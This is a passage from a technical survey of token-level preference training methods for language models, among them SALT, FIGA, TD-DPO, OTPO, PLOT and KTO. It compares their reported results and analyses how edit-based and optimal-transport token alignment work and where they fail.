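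Doctors and scribes corrected machine-written notes as part of their normal work. The training set had 1,279 pairs. Yao and colleagues started from T5-small, a small summarization model, and compared SALT with likelihood training on the corrected notes alone. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the corrected note, was 57.8 for likelihood training alone and 58.4 for SALT. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.3 and ±0.6, so the difference is not clear. With T5-large, likelihood training alone scored higher, at 64.3 compared with 63.5 for SALT, although the corrections had been made to the small model's notes.

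SALT's effect on specific words was also mixed. Compared with likelihood training alone, SALT led the model to use 5% fewer of the words editors had removed, but also 7% fewer of those they had added. Among medical terms, the model used 1% fewer of the removed ones and 7% more of the added ones.

The comparison with DPO used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. SALT scored 39.4 on ROUGE-1, while DPO scored 37.9 and 37.2 at two settings of $\beta$. Likelihood training alone scored 38.1, so a model could match DPO here without alignment or rejected responses. Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO does badly because it penalizes the whole rejected note, although most of its words also appear in the chosen one. This explanation applies only to shared words after the first edit, since an identical opening cancels out of DPO's margin.

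### Which edited tokens to penalize

*Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces FIGA, which applies the same idea to general instructions. Alpaca-7B wrote an answer to each prompt. Guo and colleagues kept the prompts on which a reward model scored that answer low and a reference answer much higher. ChatGPT then revised Alpaca's answer, changing as little as it could and using the reference answer as a guide. This produced 17,333 pairs.

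FIGA aligns each pair by Levenshtein distance, the edit count in the table above. Tokens that ChatGPT added or substituted in get a weight of 1, and training raises their probability. Tokens that it deleted or replaced get a weight of 0.5, and training lowers their probability. Kept tokens get a weight of 0.

The headline score averages seven measures of reward, knowledge, truthfulness, bias and open-ended writing:

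| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 |
| DPO | 32.7 |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with 85,000 examples | 33.1 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA without the penalty on deleted tokens | 34.2 |
| Same, but rewarding only words that are absent from the original answer | 32.7 |
| FIGA with a penalty on every deleted or replaced token | 28.1 |

The fifth and sixth rows give the most direct evidence that alignment is useful. Neither version has a penalty, and they differ only in how they pick the tokens to encourage. One uses the edit alignment, and the other checks whether a word occurs anywhere in the original answer. Alignment is 1.5 points better. But nearly three quarters of that lead comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose score ranged from 22 to 42 across the methods and variants in the paper, so the advantage may not be reliable.

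The fall to 28.1 could mean that the alignment labels many harmless tokens as bad, or it could result from the form of the penalty. To avoid the fall, FIGA penalizes a deleted token only if the model gave it a probability above about 0.55. For a bad token, FIGA minimizes $0.5 \log p$, which has no lower limit. Its push on the token's logit is $0.5(1-p)$, which is strongest for tokens to which the model already gives low probability. At $p = 0.05$ the push is 0.475, while under SALT's unlikelihood loss it would be $p$, or 0.05. The filter therefore removes the tokens that get the strongest push, whether or not their labels are correct. Guo and colleagues didn't test a penalty that fades as $p$ falls, so the cause remains open.

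FIGA without any penalty also beats DPO, by 1.5 points, although it uses the rejected answer only to locate the edits. Part of FIGA and SALT's lead may come from training directly on the likelihood of good text, which DPO doesn't do.

### Weighting only the rejected response

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind Step-DPO) stays closer to DPO. It aims to stop a model that talks with autistic children from going along with a child's mistakes or changes of subject. If a child says that excavators have wings, the model should correct this and repeat the question. The data are in Chinese, and the replies are short, about 13 to 17 characters on average. To make a pair, GPT-4.1 rewrites a bad reply into a good one, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible.

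TD-DPO finds the changes by searching for the longest run of text that both replies contain. It sets that run aside as shared, then repeats the search on what remains to the left and to the right. Applied word by word to the aspirin example, this gives the same labels as the table. The loss is the same as DPO's, except that each changed token in the rejected reply has a weight of 2 and each shared token a weight of 0.5. Every token in the chosen reply keeps a weight of 1.

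After training on 912 pairs, a GPT-4.1 judge counted how many of 182 test replies avoided going along with the child:

| Method | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.0% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.7% | 86.8% |
| OTPO | 78.6% | 79.7% | 90.1% |
| TD-DPO | 88.5% | 89.0% | 92.3% |

The ten-point lead over DPO on Llama and Yi is large, and a human expert's ratings also show it. On Qwen, the lead over OTPO, which matches tokens by meaning, is four replies, but OTPO leads by one reply when DeepSeek is the judge.

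Lai and colleagues attribute the improvement to pushing harder on the edits and less on the shared text. Their own variants suggest another cause. As in TGDPO and TIS-DPO, the unequal weights stop an identical opening from cancelling. A shared opening token with score $s$ leaves $s - 0.5s = 0.5s$ in the margin, so training raises its probability. Other ways of placing the weights change this leftover, as these results for Qwen show:

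| Where the weights apply | Left over from a shared opening token | Replies that avoid the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected reply only (TD-DPO) | $+0.5s$ | 92.3% |
| Both replies | 0 | 90.1% |
| Both replies, with shared tokens at zero | 0 | 87.9% |
| Neither reply (DPO) | 0 | 86.8% |
| Chosen reply only | $-0.5s$ | 80.8% |

The best variant trains the model to keep the shared opening likely, and the worst trains it to make the opening less likely. The chosen-only variant also writes longer, more repetitive replies, as one would expect if training made ordinary wording less likely. The three variants that do neither to the opening are within six replies of each other. The one that relies most on the alignment removes every shared token from the loss, and it gains only two replies over DPO. The variants also differ in how strongly they train on the changed tokens, so this comparison doesn't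 isolate the effect of the shared opening. Still, much of TD-DPO's benefit could come from keeping the shared text likely, and a plain likelihood term on the chosen reply might do that without any alignment.

### When the edit is known in advance

In TAB-PO, Fodeh and colleagues build each rejected JSON record by making a small change to a correct one, such as swapping a label, deleting an entry or redirecting a link. About 40% of the pairs come from cases that experts found ambiguous, and the rest imitate errors that the model made on held-out data. The location of each edit is already known, but the loss doesn't use it. TAB-PO adds an ordinary likelihood term to the DPO loss for every chosen token whose probability is below 0.87, whether or not the rejected record contains the same token. This term is meant to stop DPO from making correct tokens less likely, a known risk with near-identical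 pairs.

In one test, SciERC, the model has to find the entities in scientific abstracts, the relations between them, and the phrases that refer to the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is out of 100, was 56.6 for relations with TAB-PO and 51.1 with DPO. For matching phrases, the scores were 46.2 with TAB-PO and 40.6 with DPO. In PV-Miner, where the model classifies messages between patients and clinicians, the scores for detailed labels were 80.6 and 75.8. These scores are averages of three runs. Across models and measures, TAB-PO beat the best of six DPO-style methods in 39 of 42 comparisons.

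TAB-PO therefore does well on minimal-edit pairs without aligning them, but the likelihood term is sensitive to its threshold. When Fodeh and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the PV-Miner score for broad labels fell from 80.5 to 61.6. Plain DPO, which has no such term, scored 74.8. A weaker version of the term ought to score between 74.8 and 80.5, so something else must have gone wrong in that run.

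### Where edit alignment goes wrong

Edit alignment compares spelling, so it can't match paraphrases. If the chosen response contains "take one tablet daily" and the rejected one "take a single pill every day", only "take" matches, and the other five words of the rejected phrase count as errors even though the instruction is the same.

Reordering can be worse. Suppose one response says "Apples cost 4. Pears cost 6." and the other gives the same two sentences in the opposite order. Counting the full stops, each has eight tokens. Moving a whole sentence would take four deletions and four insertions, while leaving everything in place takes only four substitutions, which swap "Apples" with "Pears" and "4" with "6". The alignment with the fewest edits is therefore the same-index one, which keeps "cost" and the full stops but marks every informative word as changed. The longest-run search in TD-DPO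 does a little better, since it recognizes one of the sentences, but it marks the other as an error.

The opposite mistake is to match words that coincide by chance. "The dose is 5 mg" and "the rash is on the arm" share "the" and "is", so an alignment will match them. When an editor leaves a word in place, that is some evidence that the word is acceptable, because the editor read it and didn't object. A chance match between two people's texts provides no such evidence, but SALT still raises the probability of the matched word in both.

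Two correctly matched words can still have different prefixes. In the medical note, "aspirin" follows "patient takes one" in the model's version and "patient doesn't want to take" in the corrected one. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore still include the advantage of the better prefix. SALT avoids the subtraction, but labeling a word as kept doesn't determine how to train on it when the text before it has changed. SALT labels "aspirin" as kept in the model's version and so makes it more likely after "patient takes one", which is the start of the false statement that the doctor corrected. FIGA gives that token a weight of zero, and TD-DPO lowers its probability at half strength.

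### Broad rewrites and independent answers

These problems should grow as the two texts move further apart. Mishra and colleagues provide a test of this, using hospital discharge instructions. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to insert factual errors into correct summaries, then trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 made narrow edits, with a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.84 between the two versions. GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite whole sentences, and the overlap was 0.52. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' summaries for factual accuracy, where higher is better:

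| Source of the edits | Model | DPO | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-2 | 4.42 | 4.60 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 6.71 | 6.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 | 4.24 | 4.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 6.61 | 6.54 |

SALT scores higher than DPO for both models with the narrow edits and lower for both with the broad ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that sentence-level rewrites make the alignment noisy. The differences are small, though, and the test set had only 128 notes. GPT-3.5 was also the worse editor. In a small sample, medical annotators judged that 33% of its instructions for inserting errors actually inserted them, compared with 54% of GPT-4's. Poor edits would hurt DPO as well, and DPO's scores did fall, but SALT's fell further, which fits the alignment explanation.

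TD-DPO shows the same sensitivity. When Lai and colleagues stopped asking GPT-4.1 to keep its changes small, the average similarity within training pairs fell from 37% to 22%. On Qwen, TD-DPO then dropped from 92.3% to 87.9%, while OTPO dropped only from 90.1% to 89.0% and finished two replies ahead.

Alignment is hardest when neither text was written as an edit of the other. This case is also the closest to ordinary preference data, where the two answers are sampled separately. Yao and colleagues tested SALT on *imitation edits*, in which a summary that a person wrote from scratch is treated as a correction of the model's summary of the same conversation. The alignment marked 45.6% of tokens as changed, compared with 6.2% for real corrections. Yao and colleagues then stopped penalizing isolated unmatched tokens, often punctuation or plural endings, and discarded pairs in which more than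 60% of the model's tokens had changed. This filtering removed 21% of the data and reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.1%.

SALT then scored 36.6 on ROUGE-1 for conversations the model had not seen before, against 36.1 for likelihood training alone. Edit alignment can therefore help slightly with independently written texts, at least when they are short summaries of the same conversation and the worst matches have been filtered out. Yao and colleagues don't report a result without the filter.

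Guo and colleagues also trained FIGA on the original reference answers instead of ChatGPT's light revisions. The references were about 76 edits away from Alpaca's answers, compared with 39 for the revisions, and the reward model scored them much higher, at 3.9 against 1.8. Yet the average result fell from 34.9 to 31.1, slightly below Alpaca's before any FIGA training. Guo and colleagues say the references are harder to learn from because their style is unfamiliar. Badly aligned responses would also lower the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

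Yao and colleagues acknowledge that heavy editing can lead their algorithm to reward or penalize the wrong tokens. They propose recording each change as the user makes it. This would show which words the user replaced, but only when one response is a correction of the other, since two separately written responses have no editing history.

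## Aligning responses by meaning

Edit alignment compares spelling and keeps matches in order, so it misses paraphrases and sentences that have moved. *Semantic alignment* instead matches tokens whose representations are close, whatever their spelling or position. A token's representation is a list of several thousand numbers that a language model computes from the token and everything before it. The main example in preference training is OTPO, a method by Li and colleagues that finds matches using a mathematical tool called optimal transport.

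### Optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move goods from sources to destinations. Each source has a supply, each destination has a demand, and each route has a cost per unit. A *transport plan* lists the amount sent along each route. In OTPO, the sources are the chosen tokens and the destinations are the rejected tokens, so the plan is a pairing matrix. The cost of a route is the distance between the two tokens' representations.

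With $M_{i,j}$ for the cost from chosen token $i$ to rejected token $j$, $a_i$ for the supplies and $b_j$ for the demands, the problem is

$$\min_{\Gamma \ge 0} \sum_i \sum_j \Gamma_{i,j} M_{i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Gamma_{i,j} = a_i, \quad \sum_i \Gamma_{i,j} = b_j$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the chosen response is "Paris." and the rejected one is "Probably Paris." Counting the full stop as a token, the chosen response has two tokens and the rejected one has three. Each chosen token has a supply of 3 and each rejected token has a demand of 2, so both sides total 6. The costs are invented. Identical tokens have a cost of 1 instead of 0 because they follow different prefixes.

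| From chosen token | To "Probably" | To "Paris" | To "." | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | cost 2, move 1 | cost 1, move 2 | cost 3, move 0 | 3 |
| "." | cost 3, move 1 | cost 3, move 0 | cost 1, move 2 | 3 |
| Demand | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The minimum-cost plan sends 2 units from "Paris" to "Paris" and 2 from full stop to full stop, filling both destinations. The remaining unit from each source goes to "Probably". The total cost is 9, compared with 13 for moving one unit along every route. The plan corrects for the one-word shift without using any information about position.

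This plan is no use for training, though, because OTPO's loss depends only on the row and column totals of the pairing matrix, and ordinary optimal transport fixes those totals in advance. Here they are 3 and 2 whatever the costs are. The matching can affect the model only if the totals can change.

### From the plan to token weights

OTPO therefore uses *unbalanced* optimal transport, in which a token can send or receive more or less than its allotted amount, at a price. The cost $M_{i,j}$ is the Euclidean distance between the two tokens' representations in the model's last layer. With $w_c$ for the row totals and $w_r$ for the column totals, the plan minimizes

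$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{i,j} M_{i,j} + \varepsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{i,j} \log \Gamma_{i,j} + \varepsilon_2 \big[\text{KL}(w_c, \mathbf{1}) + \text{KL}(w_r, \mathbf{1})\big]$$

The first term favours close pairs. The $\varepsilon_1$ term spreads the plan over many pairs, and the $\varepsilon_2$ term keeps the totals near 1, the weight DPO gives every token. Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon_2$ to 0.2 throughout. They set $\varepsilon_1$ to 1 for UltraFeedback and summarization, and to 0.1 for HelpSteer2, a smaller preference data set.

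OTPO then discards the plan and keeps its row and column totals as token weights. It rescales them so that the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response, multiplies each token score by its weight, and applies the DPO loss to the weighted margin. For the example above, with $\varepsilon_1 = 1$, the weights are:

| Token | DPO | Equal totals only | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
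| Chosen "Paris" | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Chosen "." | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Rejected "Probably" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Rejected "Paris" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Rejected "." | 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

"Probably", the only word that the responses don't share, has the lowest weight by design. Li and colleagues reason, by analogy with a majority vote, that content found in both responses is more likely to address the question. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, where they regard shared content as a source of ambiguity.

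OTPO can match words even when the two responses put them in a different order. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the chosen response begins with "The capital of France is Paris" and the rejected response begins with "Paris is the capital of France." The words of the chosen statement have weights above 1.5, while words in the parts that differ, such as "known for its art", have weights below 0.7. An alignment that keeps matches in order could not match the whole statement.

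The extra computation grows with the product of the two response lengths, as it does for edit alignment, but Li and colleagues report only a slight increase in training time over DPO.

### Results

Li and colleagues tested OTPO on six combinations of model and data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For each combination, the best other method is the strongest of those they tested on all six. It is always SamPO or LDDPO, which both reduce the influence of the longer response without comparing the meaning of tokens.

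| Model and training data | DPO | Best other method | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 48.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 27.9% | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HelpSteer2 | 20.0% | 20.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HelpSteer2 | 16.9% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 27.3% | 28.2% | 30.4% |

For the four Llama set-ups, Li and colleagues describe OTPO's gains as 2.6% to 10.9% over DPO and 1.0% to 3.8% over the best other method. These are relative increases, equivalent to leads of 0.5 to 5.2 and 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. On Llama 3 8B with HelpSteer2, they also tested a wider range of DPO variants. The best of these, BCO, scored 29.2%, which cuts OTPO's lead to 0.4 points. OTPO comes first in all six cases, which is some evidence of a real effect, but most of its leads over the best other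 method are small for a measure that answer length still affects.

OTPO's largest gain was on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, but its raw win rate there was 47.6%, below DPO's 51.5%, as its answers were 17% shorter. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems also fell, from 75.6% before preference training to 70.5% with OTPO and 75.0% with DPO. There was no such drop for OTPO with HelpSteer2.

OTPO's lead was wider on summarization. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries of 256 posts with those of the model before preference training. The win rates were 71.9% for OTPO, 63.3% for SamPO and 54.7% for DPO. But any summary over 48 words counted as a loss, so a higher win rate could come from better summaries or from staying under the limit more often.

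Two human evaluators compared each trained version of Llama 3 8B with the original on 50 questions, and a tie counted as half a win. OTPO scored 62% with one evaluator and 64% with the other. The best scores among the other methods were 56% and 54%, so OTPO led by three to five questions. The evaluators' judgments had a correlation of only 0.37.

### Matching, weighting and equal length

OTPO changes two things at once. It gives both responses the same total weight, and it distributes that weight by similarity. Li and colleagues separated the two on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback:

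| How the method sets token weights | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% | 51.5% | 2,168 |
| Equal totals, uniform within each response | 52.6% | 46.4% | 1,796 |
| Equal totals, simple similarity | 53.3% | 46.1% | 1,757 |
| Equal totals, optimal transport (OTPO) | 53.4% | 47.6% | 1,791 |
| Optimal transport, totals as in DPO | 48.5% | 52.1% | 2,167 |

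Equal totals alone give 4.5 of the 5.2 points that OTPO gains over DPO. Optimal transport adds 0.8 points when the totals are equal and 0.4 when they are not. The simple version compares each token with the average representation of the other response instead of matching individual tokens. It scores only 0.1 points below OTPO, so in this experiment the matching adds almost nothing beyond a cruder measure of similarity.

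The mathematics suggests why. Setting the derivative of OTPO's transport objective to zero gives a formula for the weight of a chosen token, before rescaling:

$$(w_c^i)^{1+\lambda} \;\propto\; \sum_j e^{-M_{i,j}/\varepsilon_1}\,(w_r^j)^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1$$

For UltraFeedback, $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the factor $(w_r^j)^{-\lambda}$ stays close to 1 unless the weights vary enormously. The weight of token $i$ then depends mostly on how many rejected tokens are nearby, with closer ones counting for more. A token can therefore get a high weight without a counterpart, since five neighbours at a distance of 1 contribute $5 \times e^{-1} \approx 1.84$, while one perfect match at a distance of 0 contributes only 1. For HelpSteer2, $\lambda$ is 2, so rejected tokens that already have a lot of weight count for much less, and competition between tokens matters more.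 Li and colleagues ran the comparison only on UltraFeedback.

Very different plans can also produce the same weights. In the example, the plan sends 0.69 of the 1.08 units at the chosen "Paris" to the rejected "Paris" and 0.09 to the full stop. Dividing each chosen token's weight in proportion to the rejected tokens' weights, without regard to meaning, would send 0.43 to "Paris" and 0.44 to the full stop, but the weights, and therefore the training, would be the same.

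Li and colleagues do not report a control that shuffles OTPO's weights among the tokens of each response. If the win rate stayed at 53.4% after shuffling, the last 0.8 points would come from having uneven weights or from chance. If it fell to 52.6%, the gain would depend on which tokens have the high weights, although this wouldn't show that matching is the best way to find them.

### Tests by other groups

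In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used OTPO and other methods to train two versions of Llama 3 8B, one that had only basic fine-tuning and the standard instruction-tuned model. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Basic: length-controlled | Basic: raw | Instruct: length-controlled | Instruct: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 49.0% | 44.7% |
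| R-DPO | 20.9% | 15.6% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| OTPO | 24.2% | 14.4% | 51.3% | 44.7% |
| SimPO | 32.3% | 29.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 60.8% | 58.3% |

OTPO's length-controlled score is 1.4 points higher than DPO's on one model and 2.2 points higher on the other. Both leads are less than half the 5.2 points that Li and colleagues found on the instruction-tuned model. SimPO, which divides each response's score by its length and compares no tokens across responses, beats OTPO on both models. The comparison somewhat favours SimPO and R-DPO, because Huang and colleagues took tuned settings for those two from earlier work but had none for OTPO.

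In Lai and colleagues' tests on short Chinese replies, OTPO beat DPO on only one of three models. It did better than TD-DPO on broader rewrites, as one would expect from a method that doesn't rely on shared spelling.

AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues' method, compares the content of two responses without a pairing matrix. It puts both in one prompt, asks the model which is better, and records the attention on each response token as the model produces its one-token verdict. It does this once for each order of the responses and uses the averages as token weights. Each response's weights add up to its own length, as in DPO, so the gain of 11.8 points over DPO on the instruction-tuned model can't come from giving both responses the same total weight. On the basic model, AttentionPO scored slightly lower than DPO on the length-controlled measure. A plausible reason is that the basic model judges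 responses poorly, but Huang and colleagues don't test this.

### What the distances measure

Semantic alignment assumes that tokens with nearby representations have similar meanings. OTPO takes these representations from the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. Two tokens can therefore be close because the model predicts similar words after them, even if the tokens play different roles. The same word also has different representations early and late in a response because the text before it is different.

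The weights that Li and colleagues publish for another pair don't look like a ranking by meaning. The chosen response is again "The capital of France is Paris, a major European city…", but the rejected one is the looser "France's big city? That's Paris, I guess." followed by a list of writers. In the chosen response, "The" has the highest weight, at 1.48, and the comma after "Paris" is second, at 1.28. "Paris" itself has 1.24 and "capital" only 0.99. In the rejected response, "France" has a weight of 0.78 and the "'s" attached to it has 1.03.

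Li and colleagues give one piece of evidence for the weights. They replaced each token of a response with padding and measured how far the score from ArmoRM, the reward model that had labelled their training data, fell. These drops correlated with OTPO's weights at 0.76, though the example they show is a single sentence about Paris.

An *input embedding* is the fixed vector that a model's input layer stores for each entry in its vocabulary. It is the same wherever the token appears, so comparing input embeddings avoids the influence of context but can't distinguish different uses of the same token. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) criticizes *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* for using these embeddings. In its example, a wrong "2" in the rejected solution matches a correct "2" elsewhere in the chosen solution, so *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* treats the error as shared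 content.

Identical openings cause a different problem. Each shared token is at distance zero from its copy, but as in TGDPO and TIS-DPO, its scores cancel only if its two weights are equal, and in OTPO they generally aren't. Even without optimal transport, giving both responses the same total weight means that each token in an 80-token response gets a weight of 1 and each token in a 200-token response gets 0.4. If the chosen response is the shorter one, 0.6 times the score of each shared token remains in the margin, and training makes the opening more likely. If the chosen response is longer, the remainder is negative and training makes the opening less likely. Optimal transport changes these remainders further, since a token's weight then also depends on the rest of the other response. In the UltraFeedback pairs for Llama 3 8B, the chosen response was shorter more often than not, with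 a median difference of 11 tokens, so training probably made the shared opening more likely in most pairs.

### PLOT: transport over the vocabulary

Another method uses optimal transport without aligning responses at all. PLOT, from Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, transports the model's next-token probabilities towards a single target distribution over the vocabulary. To build the target, it calculates each token's share of all the chosen text in the data set and subtracts its share of all the rejected text. The transport cost becomes an extra term in the loss of an existing method such as DPO:

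$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLOT}}, \qquad \alpha = 8$$

The method weights each move of probability from one token to another by the difference in length between their embedding vectors. This makes the problem one-dimensional and fast to solve. The method sorts the vocabulary by vector length and adds up the gaps between the two cumulative distributions. Training time rose from 487 to 501 seconds. But a vector's length captures little of its meaning. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions and both have length 5, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the measured distance.

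The target is odd as well. Write $d_v$ for token $v$'s share of the chosen text minus its share of the rejected text. Some of these differences are negative, so Zhu, Bai and colleagues subtract the smallest one, $d_{\min}$, from all of them and then rescale. Since the differences add up to zero, the result for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens is

$$P_v = \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{d_v}{|d_{\min}|}\Big)$$

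A token that is equally common in both kinds of text gets a target probability of $1/n$, or about 0.0008% for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Even a token whose $d_v$ is 100 times $|d_{\min}|$ would get less than 0.1%. The target is therefore almost uniform, and is the same after every prefix.

PLOT nonetheless made models harder to attack. Zhu, Bai and colleagues trained three models on 4,000 examples each with four base methods, then counted how often six kinds of attack drew out harmful content. Adding PLOT lowered the success rate in all 72 comparisons. For Llama 3.2 3B trained with DPO, the rate fell from 8.5% to 4.4% for simple harmful requests written by another model, and from 30.1% to 26.8% for the strongest attack. With PLOT added, this model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.1%, compared with 13.6% with DPO alone and 17.9% before either was applied.

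Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the embeddings. When Zhu, Bai and colleagues treated every pair of different tokens as equally far apart, the success rate for simple requests was 4.9%, far below DPO's 8.5%. Because the target is so flat, the extra term may work partly by discouraging confident predictions. Training with an exactly uniform target would show whether the token frequencies, the only preference information in PLOT's loss, contribute anything.

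## Dropping the pair

Token matching becomes less reliable as two responses have less in common. *Unpaired training* avoids this problem by using single responses, each labeled good or bad, so their lengths and formats don't need to match. These labels are also easier to collect than comparisons, since a user can judge one answer by clicking a thumbs-up button.

### KTO and its reference point

The best-known unpaired method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory models how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a *value function* describes how good or bad it feels. Losses usually weigh more than equal gains.

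In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio $\rho(y)$, the total of a response's token scores. With $z_0$ for the reference point, the value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta[z_0 - \rho(y)]\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is $\lambda_D - v$ or $\lambda_U - v$. Training therefore pushes good responses above the reference point and bad ones below it. Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO has no extra aversion to losses unless the developer adds it. When one label is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the good responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

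DPO fits the same scheme if the rejected response's log-ratio serves as the reference point. KTO uses the KL divergence of the model in training from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the answers that the model itself would write to the prompt. In theory, this does much of a partner's work. For the best model under a reward $r$, the relation behind DPO gives

$$\beta[\rho(y) - z_0(x)] = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

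The prompt's constant $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in a pair, leaving how much better the response is than the model's average answer to that prompt.

Sampling those answers during training would be slow, so KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the resulting log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. If a batch contains a tax question and a request for a poem, the poem may be scored as an answer to the tax question. Every example in the batch gets the same reference point, so the constants of individual prompts no longer cancel.

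### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three preference data sets, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example. When the models had first been fine-tuned on good answers, KTO roughly matched DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, while the models trained with DPO gave much longer, rambling answers. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

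They also trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's $\log\sigma$ curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |

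The one-response version keeps only half the data and has no pairs, yet it beats DPO by 10 points on GSM8K. The last row suggests that most of this advantage has little to do with pairing. With DPO's curve, KTO is still unpaired, but its lead over DPO on GSM8K falls from 13.5 points to 2.5, and it scores slightly below DPO on BIG-Bench Hard. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and only the larger gaps are good evidence of a difference.

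The two curves treat badly ranked responses differently. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a good response scores 50 below the reference point. The $\log\sigma$ curve pushes it up with strength $0.99\beta$, and KTO's curve with strength $0.007\beta$. KTO's weak push protects the model if the label is wrong, but it also means KTO hardly learns from a correctly labeled example that is merely hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better when labels are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

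They also prove that the model that minimises DPO's loss can favour an answer that most raters rejected. With a 60–40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens only if the reference model made the minority's answer at least 58 times as probable as the majority's. KTO avoids this because its target doesn't depend on the size of the majority. If a share $P$ of raters call a response good, KTO's average loss with equal weights and a fixed reference point is $P + (1-2P)\,\sigma(\beta[\rho(y) - z_0])$. For any $P$ above one half, the loss keeps falling as the response's score rises, so 51% agreement leads to the same target as 99%. If the loss used $\log\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, it would be lowest where $\sigma$ equals $P$.

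Two further experiments removed partners from the data. On OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, keeping one response per prompt cut the data by 72%. Mistral 7B trained with KTO on this smaller set had a win rate of 63.1% against the fine-tuning answers, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals, about ±3.6 points, overlap. In the other experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses, which left most of the bad ones without a partner, and gave the remaining good responses about 13 times the usual weight. A 7-billion-parameter Llama trained this way still did better than with DPO on the full data.

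### Matching sorted scores

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) presents Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which compares good and bad responses as two groups. AOT aims for the good group to score higher at every rank, with its worst response above the bad group's worst, its median above the bad group's median, and so on. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

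To measure how far a model is from that goal, AOT sorts the log-ratios of each group and compares them in order. With $u^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest good score and $v^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest bad one, the loss over $n$ responses of each kind is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma\big(\beta[u^{(i)} - v^{(i)}]\big)$$

This is also an optimal transport problem, because matching in sorted order gives the lowest total loss of all one-to-one pairings when the loss is convex. AOT sorts whole responses, so the matching doesn't depend on their length or wording. In practice it sorts only the responses in the current batch, up to 35 per processor in these experiments, and its scores rose with the batch size.

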